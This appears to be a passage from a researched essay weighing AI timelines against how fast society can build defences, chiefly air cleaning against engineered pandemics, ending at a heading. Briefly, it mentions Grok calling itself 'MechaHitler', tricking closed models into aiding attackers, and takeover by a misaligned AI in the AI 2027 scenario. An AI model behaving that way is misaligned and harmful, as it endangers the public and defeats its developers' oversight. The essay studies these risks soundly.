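In his group's own positive scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) gives the reasoning: people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Ten years would be enough to refit public buildings twice at today's pace. Even so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the United States in the scenario devotes only a small fraction of its explosive economic growth to defensive acceleration. The AI Futures Project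 calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, supports it but says it isn't likely to happen.

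## The case that slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about who would win, but both are writing about a world that AI transforms within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will instead change the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the models themselves improve very fast. On that schedule, a five-year refit of public buildings looks easy to complete in time.

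### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods (such as large language models), the development of those methods into products, and people's decisions to use the products. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. Benchmarks mostly measure the invention of methods, so scores can rise quickly while hospitals and factories change little.

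Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study, which listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Safety is a major reason newer techniques are adopted slowly. A sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, an American health-records company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. With electricity, the delay came from having to redesign factories around production lines before owners saved much. It barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

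Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone lets it make important decisions, and they think a system that followed instructions dangerously literally would fail those early tests. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They take misuse more seriously, but doubt that developers can prevent it by building safeguards into the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is marketing or fraud, so the main defences have to be outside the model, in spam filters and secure browsers.

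Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does, and reject nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict who can obtain powerful AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a milder version of this case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. An air filter is one example, since it reduces the number of people a released pathogen infects without making the AI less capable or less widespread. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly do without such controls.

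### The reply from the AI 2027 side

The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. It gave the example of the social network X, which had just released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler", X briefly took it down, and millions of people went back to asking it for facts. The group also cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt AI.

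Its better argument is that a takeover wouldn't require most doctors or factories to use AI. The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology replied in September 2025 that the rebuttal "mostly talks past us", and that access to a product is weak evidence of how much people use it or what for. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

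Those figures are now old, and use has probably grown since. They still support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the ordinary economy, where a tool has to fit into millions of people's work. They are weaker evidence against the takeover argument, because one company and one defence ministry could adopt AI quickly even if everyone else were slow. Quick adoption by so few organisations makes it harder to explain the scenario's robot factories, and the AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers to adoption.

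The two sides also disagree about AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it because they think better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system, such as regulation and the need for real-world testing. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence that AI is moving toward this, though AI can speed up human researchers without being able to replace them.

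In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if developers built and deployed such systems within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. So slow adoption leaves decades to adapt only if strong AGI doesn't arrive first, and a government can't know that in advance.

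### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI may advance quickly, so her case for having time to adapt doesn't depend on slow progress. She writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox is one such fixed level, so any attempt to keep it from terrorists indefinitely must become more invasive every year and will still work less well.

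After frontier AI systems gain a capability, but before it becomes widely available, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. She suggests using it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security.

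The buffer may be short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months. Both estimates use a general index of ability, and the lag can differ for the skills an attacker needs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. That would raise Epoch's average to about eight months, though some private tests may exaggerate the gap by running open models on poor-quality hosting.

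Attackers might not have to wait for an open-weight model. They could trick a closed model into helping them, or steal it, which would leave defenders almost no time to adapt.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay the release of open equivalents, which moves the end back, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, which moves the start forward. She thought in 2025 that the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, so that buffer had begun. In terms of deployment lag, a defence arrives in time if

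L ≤ f + g

where L is the deployment lag, g is the time from the frontier to wide availability, and f is how long before the frontier reaches the capability people start installing the defence. If g is four months, a software fix that takes three months to reach most machines arrives in time even without any forecast. A five-year refit must begin 56 months before the frontier model exists. For buildings, then, almost all the time has to come from foresight, and from people acting on it.

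Toner doesn't promise the buffers will be long enough. She is pessimistic about people's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than themselves.

### When an attacker needs only one gap

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* and acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on whether society invests in resilience.

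Slow adoption would hold back the AI in *AI 2027*, which needs robots and factories, far more than it would hold back a terrorist with a downloaded model. But the schools and hospitals that would install the defences are the kind of organisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as slow to change. Their evidence about adoption is therefore a reason to expect protection against misuse to arrive late.

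Defenders often have a second disadvantage because they must cover everything, while an attacker needs only one gap. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines, each with a 99.9% chance of being up to date, and a single outdated machine lets an intruder in. The chance that all of them are up to date is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Screening DNA orders has the same weakness, since a buyer refused by 19 suppliers can still order from a twentieth that accepts.

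Air cleaning is different because a virus can't search for the building without filters. Take an outbreak in which each person infects three others and each round of infection takes five days. Suppose filters prevent 75% of transmission where people install them, which is Buterin's fourfold cut, and that everyone mixes at random. With a share c of buildings refitted,

R = 3 × (1 − 0.75c)

The table follows from this formula. The third column gives the time it takes for the number of new infections per round to grow from 100 to a million, and the last column assumes that nobody responds in any other way.

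| Buildings refitted | R | Time from 100 to a million | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42 days | 94% |
| 20% | 2.55 | 49 days | 90% |
| 40% | 2.1 | 62 days | 82% |
| 50% | 1.88 | 73 days | 76% |
| All | 0.75 | never | very few |

Filtering the air in half the buildings doesn't stop this epidemic, but it gives people another month to hand out masks and close public places. This benefit depends on people using both filtered and unfiltered buildings. If half the population used only filtered buildings and the other half only unfiltered ones, the disease would spread through the second group at full speed and reach a million people in about 45 days. A programme that refits rich districts and skips poor ones would be closer to that case. The model also overstates the benefit by counting every infection as if it happened in a building someone could refit, when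 many happen at home.

Software doesn't always favour the attacker either. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads more slowly when many machines are immune, although it may still cross the internet in minutes. A well-designed network also makes an intruder pass several barriers. If three independent barriers each stop 70% of attempts, fewer than 3% get through. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor note that biological attackers must obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text, so defenders can intervene at any of these steps.

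Detection can even reverse the asymmetry between attacker and defender, because the attacker then has to go unnoticed everywhere. If ten sampling sites each had an independent 20% chance of catching a new pathogen early, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 89%.

A defence that is 90% complete may be worth little if the attacker can choose where to strike and one success exposes everything else, as on a poorly divided network. Where neither condition holds, people benefit once the first few buildings are protected.

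### Slowing AI to gain time

The other way to have defences ready in time is to delay the danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved towards this position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In September he asked for an extra year or two.

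Such a delay, d, would relax the earlier condition to L ≤ f + g + d. If d were two years, the five-year refit could begin as late as 32 months before the frontier reached the dangerous capability, instead of 56.

But this holds only if the developers of open-weight models slow down as well. If the leading companies paused for a year and the others kept working independently, the others would catch up after about four months. Terrorists would then get the capability at about the same time as before, and defenders would lose the months when only the leaders had it. The top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company, so an American slowdown would need Chinese cooperation to help much against misuse. It might do more against takeover by a misaligned AI, because that risk comes mainly from the most capable systems.

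At today's pace, one extra year would pay for a fifth of the refit and two years for two-fifths. In the simple model above, one year's work would delay the millionth infection by about a week, and two years' work by about three weeks. Governments could do better by starting with the hospitals, schools and stations where the most people mix. They could also use the time for measures that need less construction, such as stockpiling masks, setting up sampling sites and requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Two years is plenty of time to update software, but perhaps not to replace old power station equipment that can't be updated.

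Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to gain time by restricting AI. In a 2026 essay, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economic argument but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They argue that nuclear controls were enforceable, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They think nonproliferation could gain a few months at most, and that longer delays would require governments to license models and restrict what researchers publish. They are more open to testing models before release if it gives defenders a head start.

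A few months matter more for software than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because fixes can spread in that time, but they hardly matter for buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they argue that restrictions tempt governments because the executive branch can impose them alone, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president might order a slowdown in an afternoon, but thousands of school districts would still have to find the money for filters.

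## How air cleaning reduces infection and what it would cost

Buterin's fourfold cut in transmission is realistic only if equipment can supply enough clean air to a room and enough infections happen in rooms with that equipment.

People with a respiratory infection breathe out particles that carry the virus. Large particles land within about two metres, while the smallest can float for hours and infect someone on the far side of the room. Air cleaning mostly removes the floating ones. Engineers measure it in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the volume of clean air a room gets in an hour, by any method, divided by the room's volume. One air change doesn't remove all the particles, because the clean air mixes with the dirty air. Removing 90% of the floating particles takes 69 minutes at 2 eACH and 17 minutes at 8 eACH.

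Most buildings are near the bottom of this scale. In the National Academies' workshop summary *Management of Indoor Air and Airborne Pathogens* (2023), Paula Olsiewski of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives typical rates of about 1 for naturally ventilated homes, 2 to 3 for schools and 6 to 12 for hospitals.

### Methods of cleaning the air

Ventilation brings in outdoor air through windows or with fans and ducts. Unlike a particle filter, it also removes carbon dioxide and fumes, but heating or cooling the incoming air costs money. The non-profits 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, which published a joint report on indoor air and pandemics, consider high-volume ventilation expensive and, in many existing buildings, impossible. Many schools don't even have adequate ordinary ventilation. Lau, Bovaird and Nosham (2026), in *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms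 on Indoor Air Quality*, found that 68% of the Nebraska classrooms they studied were under-ventilated by the usual American standard.

Filter units use a fan to push indoor air through dense fibres. A HEPA filter, the usual high-efficiency type, catches nearly all the particles that reach it. Owners can fit better filters in existing ducts or plug in portable units, so filtration is the easiest method to add to an old building. It is practical up to about 8 to 12 eACH.

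The main limit is noise. The purifiers that Lau and colleagues compared produced 22 to 54 decibels, roughly from a whisper to a quiet conversation, and people turn loud machines down. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in England at low settings, chosen so that residents would tolerate them. Each communal unit supplied 160 cubic metres of clean air an hour, and each bedroom unit supplied 60. Raising a 200 cubic metre classroom from 2 to 8 eACH takes another 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which would require eight of the English communal units, or two or three of the Nebraska purifiers at their full rated flow.

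Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at 254 nanometres, which damages a microbe's genetic material so that it can't reproduce. The light also injures skin and eyes, so installers put the lamps inside ducts or aim them across the room above people's heads. Upper-room lamps are silent and treat a large volume of air at once, but they need a high enough ceiling, careful installation and air currents that carry microbes up to the light.

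*Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students* describes a preschool that installed upper-room lamps in December 1945. Outside the summer months, absences for respiratory illness fell to between a third and a half of their earlier level. This is a before-and-after comparison in a single preschool, and other early school studies had mixed results.

Far-UVC lamps emit a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres. The dead outer layer of the skin and the tear film absorb most of this light before it reaches living cells, so a lamp can shine directly on people. It can treat the air between two people who are talking, which a filter in the corner can't do in time. It also disinfects surfaces. The lamps are silent and need little more than a mounting and a power supply, but their purple glow can disturb sleep.

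### The safety of far-UVC

The evidence best supports using far-UVC within existing exposure limits. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) limited exposure to 23 millijoules per square centimetre per day in Danish care homes. The review *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* supports use within such guidelines but leaves open how much more exposure would be safe.

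Animal experiments suggest a wide safety margin for skin. In an experiment described in slides on the website of the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, Welch and colleagues gave 96 hairless mice daily doses of zero to 400 millijoules for 66 weeks. The highest dose was about 17 times the Danish limit. They reported no evidence that the light caused skin cancer. Less is known about eyes and about people with unusually sensitive skin, according to *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, a summary of research for donors.

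Light at 222 nanometres also turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with common indoor chemicals to form other pollutants. Fresh air dilutes these, so the risk is greatest in badly ventilated rooms, which are also the rooms that most need disinfection. Kristensen and colleagues' first ozone measurements were below their monitor's detection limit, but they point out that most of the evidence comes from small, unoccupied rooms. Ventilation also brings in ozone from outdoors, where Lau and colleagues measured an average of 32 parts per billion, compared with 9 inside the schools they studied. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* suggests that future lamps near 230 nanometres would make less ozone.

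### From clean air to infection risk

The Wells-Riley formula, which researchers developed to study measles, converts clean air into a risk of infection:

P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the probability that a susceptible person in the room becomes infected. I is the number of infectious people present, q is the number of infectious doses each of them emits per hour, p is the volume of air a person breathes per hour, and t is the time in hours. Q is the volume of clean air the room gets per hour, which equals the eACH multiplied by the room's volume. An infectious dose here means the amount that would infect 63% of the people who inhaled it.

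Once the air reaches a steady state, each cubic metre contains Iq/Q doses, so someone who breathes in pt cubic metres inhales Iqpt/Q doses on average. Because doses arrive at random, the probability of inhaling none is exp(−Iqpt/Q), and anyone who inhales at least one becomes infected.

A 200 cubic metre classroom might hold one infected person, who emits 10 doses an hour, and 24 susceptible people, who each breathe 0.5 cubic metres of air an hour and stay for six hours. At 2 eACH, the flow of clean air, Q, is 400 cubic metres an hour. The average dose is then 10 × 0.5 × 6 / 400 = 0.075, which gives each susceptible person a 7.2% risk of infection. At 8 eACH, Q is 1,600 and the risk is 1.9%. The expected number of infections falls from 1.7 to 0.45.

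The gain from even cleaner air depends on how contagious the disease is. The last column in this table is for an infected person who emits 1,000 doses an hour.

| Clean air | Risk at 10 doses an hour | Risk at 1,000 doses an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 eACH | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 eACH | 1.9% | 85% |
| 35 eACH | 0.4% | 35% |
| 184 eACH | 0.08% | 8% |

At 8 eACH, clean air prevents most of the infections it could prevent for an ordinary disease. An attacker might prefer an extremely contagious disease, which most people would still catch during a day in a classroom with hospital-grade air. Only ultraviolet light could plausibly deliver the rates in the last two rows, so the strongest claims for it matter most for the most contagious diseases.

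The formula assumes that the air mixes perfectly, but a pupil sitting beside the infected person inhales more of their exhaled air than one by the window. It also leaves out infection through touch and face-to-face contact. And a classroom upgrade doesn't reduce infection at home, where people spend far longer together in poorly ventilated rooms.

### Doubts about very high rates

*Exploring far-UVC*, an introduction written for the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a study in which far-UVC achieved 184 equivalent air changes an hour (eACH). Kristensen and colleagues give a range of 35 to 184 eACH for airborne bacteria, at light levels of 0.1 to 2.7 microwatts per square centimetre. They also cite a study that reported 1,480 eACH at 0.82 microwatts, which is about eight times the top of that range at less than a third of the highest light level. The figures therefore depend heavily on the microbe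 and the method.

A commenter on the forum post by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities doubted any ultraviolet estimate in the hundreds. Many of these estimates use coronaviruses, which are easier to kill with ultraviolet than some other viruses. Poliovirus and rotavirus need four to five times the dose at 254 nanometres. The commenter also thought that most of the high figures came from computer models, which may assume better conditions than real rooms have. The post's author accepted this doubt and said that all the estimates they had seen were for SARS-CoV-2 or tuberculosis. The commenter later added that influenza and other likely pandemic viruses might turn out to be as sensitive as coronaviruses, which would weaken the objection.

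A rough calculation supports the doubt. At one microwatt per square centimetre, air receives 3.6 millijoules an hour. The commenter quotes research in which one millijoule or less at 222 nanometres inactivates 90% of coronaviruses. Each 90% reduction equals 2.3 air changes, so the lamp provides

3.6 × 2.3 = about 8 eACH

The true figure could be several times higher, because some microbes are more sensitive when they float in dry air. But reaching 1,480 eACH at 0.82 microwatts would require a microbe about 200 times as sensitive as this estimate assumes. Even the low figure is useful, because adding 8 silent air changes an hour to a school's existing 2 or 3 would bring it up to hospital levels.

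Overestimating the rate makes ultraviolet look too cheap. The report by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimates that conventional upper-room ultraviolet costs about $14 per eACH per year. The commenter's rough model gave about $100, mainly because the commenter assumed fewer air changes.

### Trials in care homes and schools

Air cleaners tested in buildings where people live and work do clean the air, but their effect on illness is much less certain. *Air cleaners and respiratory infections in schools*, a study of two Swiss classes with 38 students, found that HEPA units cut particles by 77%.

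Hay and colleagues ran the largest of the care-home trials. For one winter, they randomly assigned 95 English homes either to use HEPA units in communal rooms and bedrooms or to carry on as usual. Four homes withdrew, and staff in the other 91 recorded the symptoms of 1,158 residents every day. A smaller Australian trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, compared 135 residents' infections with and without a HEPA purifier in the bedroom. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) tested ultraviolet appliances in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian homes, alternating six-week periods with the light on and off for about two years.

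In the Nebraska trial, Lau and colleagues randomly assigned 317 classrooms to one of three kinds of filtering purifier or to a machine with no filter. Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025) also used sham purifiers in their study of 200 American classrooms, *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, and measured viruses in the air. Bonan, Granella and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Milan, described in *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools*.

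| Trial | Equipment | Result (95% interval where available) |
|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | HEPA, bedrooms and communal rooms | 8% fewer respiratory infections (36% fewer to 33% more) |
| *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* | HEPA, bedrooms | 25% of residents infected with purifiers, 34% without; not significant |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Ultraviolet, communal areas | 9% fewer infections (23% fewer to 9% more) |
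| Lau and colleagues | HEPA, some with carbon filters or ultraviolet | No overall effect on illness absence across the year |
| Sun and colleagues | HEPA, classrooms | Odds of high viral exposure halved (92% lower to 225% higher) |
| *Air cleaners and respiratory infections in schools* | HEPA, classrooms | 27% lower infection risk (56% lower to 18% higher) |
| Bonan and colleagues | Air purifiers, classrooms | 12.5% less absence |

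Most of these results suggest a benefit, but nearly all are also consistent with no benefit. The clearest success, in Milan, may have come more from reducing pollution than from preventing infection, because the city's air is poor and the purifiers cut fine particles by 32%. Shoubridge and colleagues found 12.2% fewer infections a week when they analysed the whole two years together, but they chose that analysis after the trial had run longer than planned. Lau and colleagues suggest that purifiers reduced absence in autumn and spring, but they saw little effect in winter, when influenza peaks.

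Small doses of clean air explain part of this. One of Hay and colleagues' communal units would add only 0.8 eACH to the 200 cubic metre room in the earlier example. By the Wells-Riley formula, that lowers the risk from 7.2% to 5.2%, a cut of 28%. Hay and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 50% cut, and they acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out a 25% cut. They doubt that residents would have accepted more or stronger units, given the noise, cost and cold draughts. The four purifiers in each of Sun and colleagues' classrooms roughly doubled the clean air. By the formula, this would roughly halve the airborne virus, which matches their central estimate, but the trial was far too small to confirm it.

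Another possible explanation is that people caught infections by other routes. Carers wash, dress and feed frail residents at close range, and Hay and colleagues think long-range spread through the air may be a minor route in care homes. If so, stronger machines would not help much there, though they might in an office. Children in filtered classrooms can also still catch infections at home or on the bus. A trial in a few classrooms therefore can't measure the full benefit of cleaning the air in every building, which would also reduce the number of infected people entering each room.

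The evidence on far-UVC is weaker still. Kristensen and colleagues put lamps in two Danish care homes and compared them with ten homes that had none, but did not assign the homes at random. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% lower in the home with lamps in common rooms only, and 31% lower in the home that had them in bedrooms too. Extra lamps are unlikely to reduce the benefit, so other differences between the homes probably explain much of the result. The count also included urinary infections, which clean air is unlikely to prevent, and one of the researchers worked for the lamps' manufacturer.

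Two randomised trials should provide better evidence. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes, and *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of ultraviolet air disinfection in French nursing homes.

The trials so far give little reason to expect large benefits from a few quiet machines. They don't test the effect of having 8 eACH or more in nearly every shared building.

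### From one room to a whole population

1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities tried to estimate that larger effect. They think ideal use of ventilation, filtration and ultraviolet light in all US public buildings would cut the transmission of respiratory illness by 30 to 75%, with a median estimate of 52.5%. Cutting transmission by a fraction c divides R by 1/(1 − c), so the median estimate corresponds to dividing R by 2.1, and the range to dividing it by 1.4 to 4, which puts Buterin's fourfold cut at the top of the range.

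The estimate is rough. Its median is the exact midpoint of its range, and expert reviewers asked for a clearer statement that no existing model connects infection in rooms and buildings to spread through a population. The estimate also depends heavily on what "public buildings" means. If the term covered only government property, even the low end would be hard to believe, so it presumably includes offices, shops, restaurants and similar places.

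In the classroom example, going from 2 to 8 eACH cut the risk by 74%. If the same reduction applied in all upgraded buildings, and 40% of all infections happened through shared air there, total transmission would fall by 30%. If 70% did, it would fall by 52%, close to the median. Even if every infection happened there, transmission would fall by 74%, just short of a fourfold reduction. Buterin's figure therefore requires either much more air cleaning than 8 eACH or upgrades to homes as well.

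If the median replaces his fourfold cut, his three layers of protection reduce transmission by a factor of about 9.5 instead of 18, and measles would keep spreading with an R of 1.3 to 1.9. The earlier example of a half-finished refit, in which each person infects three others, also looks too hopeful, because a 52.5% cut leaves R at 1.4 even after a complete refit. New infections would still reach a million per round, but after 130 days instead of 42. Air cleaning alone would probably slow a severe pandemic without stopping it, though the three extra months would be valuable for making masks, tests and vaccines.

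### Cost, lamps and standards

1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that upgrading all US public buildings would cost $120 to $420 billion, or about $350 to $1,250 per American. They value a 1% reduction in the risk of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at $100 billion, so the programme would pay for itself if it lowered that risk by 1.2% to 4.2%, depending on the cost.

Hay and colleagues price a HEPA unit at £240, plus £27 a year for electricity and £62 a year for filters, so five years of upkeep costs nearly twice as much as the unit itself. At those prices, buying 15 units for each of England's roughly 15,000 care homes and running them for five years would cost about £154 million.

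Far-UVC looks like excellent value in models. *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) simulated restaurants, offices and waiting rooms in Switzerland and Germany, and compared healthcare savings, economic gains and healthier years of life with the cost of buying and running the lamps.

| Scenario | Benefit per unit of cost, Switzerland | Benefit per unit of cost, Germany |
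|---|---|---|
| Normal winter (22 weeks) | 30 to 290 | 10 to 110 |
| COVID-like pandemic (4-week wave) | 65 to 430 | 30 to 190 |
| Severe pandemic (8-week wave) | 2,300 to 20,500 | 1,000 to 9,000 |

These ratios assume that the lamps prevent as many infections in a real restaurant as in the model, and Matysik and colleagues call for real-world validation. But even if the lamps prevented only a tenth of the predicted infections, they would roughly break even in the worst case, a normal German winter.

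Price and supply remain obstacles. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped* describes the cost as falling but still high compared with conventional ultraviolet, and 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities consider it too high for mass use. Nearly all current systems use krypton chloride lamps, and cheaper solid-state sources are in development. Kristensen and colleagues used five lamps in a 78-square-metre common room, so a typical classroom would need about four. More than 50 million American children attend school. At 20 children per class, they would fill about 2.5 million classrooms, which would need about 10 million lamps. Each $100 in the price of a lamp would therefore add about $1 billion to the total cost.

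Manufacturers have little reason to build factories for that many lamps until buyers trust the technology, and buyers are waiting for evidence. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity argues that no company can afford the studies that cautious public institutions expect. Purchase commitments could provide the demand, but someone would still have to pay for those studies.

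Buyers also need to know how much clean air is enough. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that writes the main ventilation standards, has long required 6.7 litres of outdoor air per second per person in classrooms for children aged nine and over. That rule was written for general air quality and has no infection target. In 2023 ASHRAE published Standard 241, which sets an infection target for periods of high risk. For a classroom, the target is 20 litres of clean air per second per person, and filtered or disinfected air counts towards it. With 25 people in the 200 cubic metre room, the older standard works out at 3 eACH and Standard 241 at 9.

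ASHRAE Standard 241 becomes binding only when a government writes it into law or a building owner puts it into a contract. A school with 2 or 3 air changes an hour would have to at least triple its supply of clean air to meet the standard.

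## How quickly schools improved their air during COVID-19

ASHRAE didn't publish its infection standard until 2023, so schools that wanted cleaner air during the pandemic had to start without it. But American schools received $190 billion in federal relief, according to Chalkbeat's *Schools are using COVID relief for building upgrades that will take years*, and the US Department of Education encouraged them to spend some of it on ventilation. Their experience is the best-documented test of how fast people can refit buildings when funding isn't the main obstacle.

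Many schools had needed better ventilation for years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, surveyed school districts in the autumn before the pandemic. Its report *K-12 Education* (2020) estimates that about 36,000 schools, roughly one in three, needed new or updated heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) systems. About half of districts paid for their buildings mainly from local sources such as property taxes, and voters could reject the funding. In Dearborn, Michigan, a bond for school upgrades failed by a few hundred votes in November 2019. Federal relief gave districts money without a local vote. The education news site K-12 Dive reports that 1,433 of 2,742 districts planned HVAC work in early 2022.

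### What the surveys found

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published two surveys of what schools had done to improve their air. *Ventilation Improvements Among K–12 Public School Districts* (Mark-Carew, Kang and colleagues, 2023) is based on telephone interviews with district offices from August to December 2022, more than two years into the pandemic. Staff in 8,410 districts answered, a response rate of 64.2%. Interviewers asked which measures applied to at least half of a district's schools.

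| Measure | Done or under way in most schools | Not done | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air kept moving, for example with open windows or fans | 50.7% | 16.1% | 33.1% |
| HVAC replaced or upgraded | 33.9% | 22.7% | 43.4% |
| HEPA air cleaners | 28.0% | 25.4% | 46.6% |
| Germicidal ultraviolet | 8.2% | 47.6% | 44.2% |

Depending on the measure and the type of district, 28 to 60% of answers were unknown or missing. The true share of districts with HEPA cleaners could be anywhere from 28%, if no district with an unknown answer had them, to 75%, if all of those districts did. Mark-Carew and colleagues think district staff probably underreported improvements they hadn't heard about. But a district office that had bought HEPA cleaners for most of its schools would usually know, so the true share is probably closer to 28% than to 75%.

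The count also gives a small rural district the same weight as a large city district. Rural districts were 53% of those that answered but taught 16% of the pupils. Weighting cities, suburbs, towns and rural areas by number of pupils raises the HEPA figure only slightly, to about 30%.

In February and March 2022, Pampati, Rasberry and colleagues surveyed principals and school nurses online for *Ventilation Improvement Strategies Among K–12 Public Schools* (2022). Portable HEPA cleaners were used in classrooms at 28.2% of schools, and 38.5% had replaced or upgraded their HVAC systems. Another 13.6% of respondents didn't know whether their school used the cleaners, so the share would be 42% if all of those schools did. Cheap measures were much more common, with about two-thirds of schools opening windows. City schools were more than twice as likely as rural ones to use HEPA cleaners in classrooms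 (37.7% against 15.6%).

Only 420 schools, 26% of the sample, answered this survey. Pampati and colleagues adjusted for the low response rate, but schools that had done more may still have been more likely to reply. The two HEPA figures agree partly by chance, because one counts schools that used air cleaners in classrooms and the other counts districts where most schools had them or were getting them. Neither figure shows how many classrooms in a school had a cleaner or how often teachers turned it on.

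A rough calculation shows what such coverage would be worth in a severe pandemic. Suppose that 28% of all public buildings had excellent air cleaning, and that the benefit rose in proportion to coverage. The estimated 52.5% cut in transmission from refitting every public building would then shrink to

0.28 × 52.5% = about 15%

The table applies this to the earlier example of an outbreak with an R of 3.

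| Buildings with clean air | Cut in transmission | R | Time for new infections per round to grow from 100 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 42 days |
| 28% | 15% | 2.56 | 49 days |
| 75% | 39% | 1.83 | 77 days |
| All | 52.5% | 1.43 | 130 days |

Cleaning the air in 28% of buildings gains a week, while cleaning it in all of them gains almost three months. Each additional building adds more time than the last because growth slows sharply as R approaches 1. A week probably overstates what schools achieved, since one or two purifiers in a classroom clean much less air than the 52.5% estimate assumes.

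### Why construction took years

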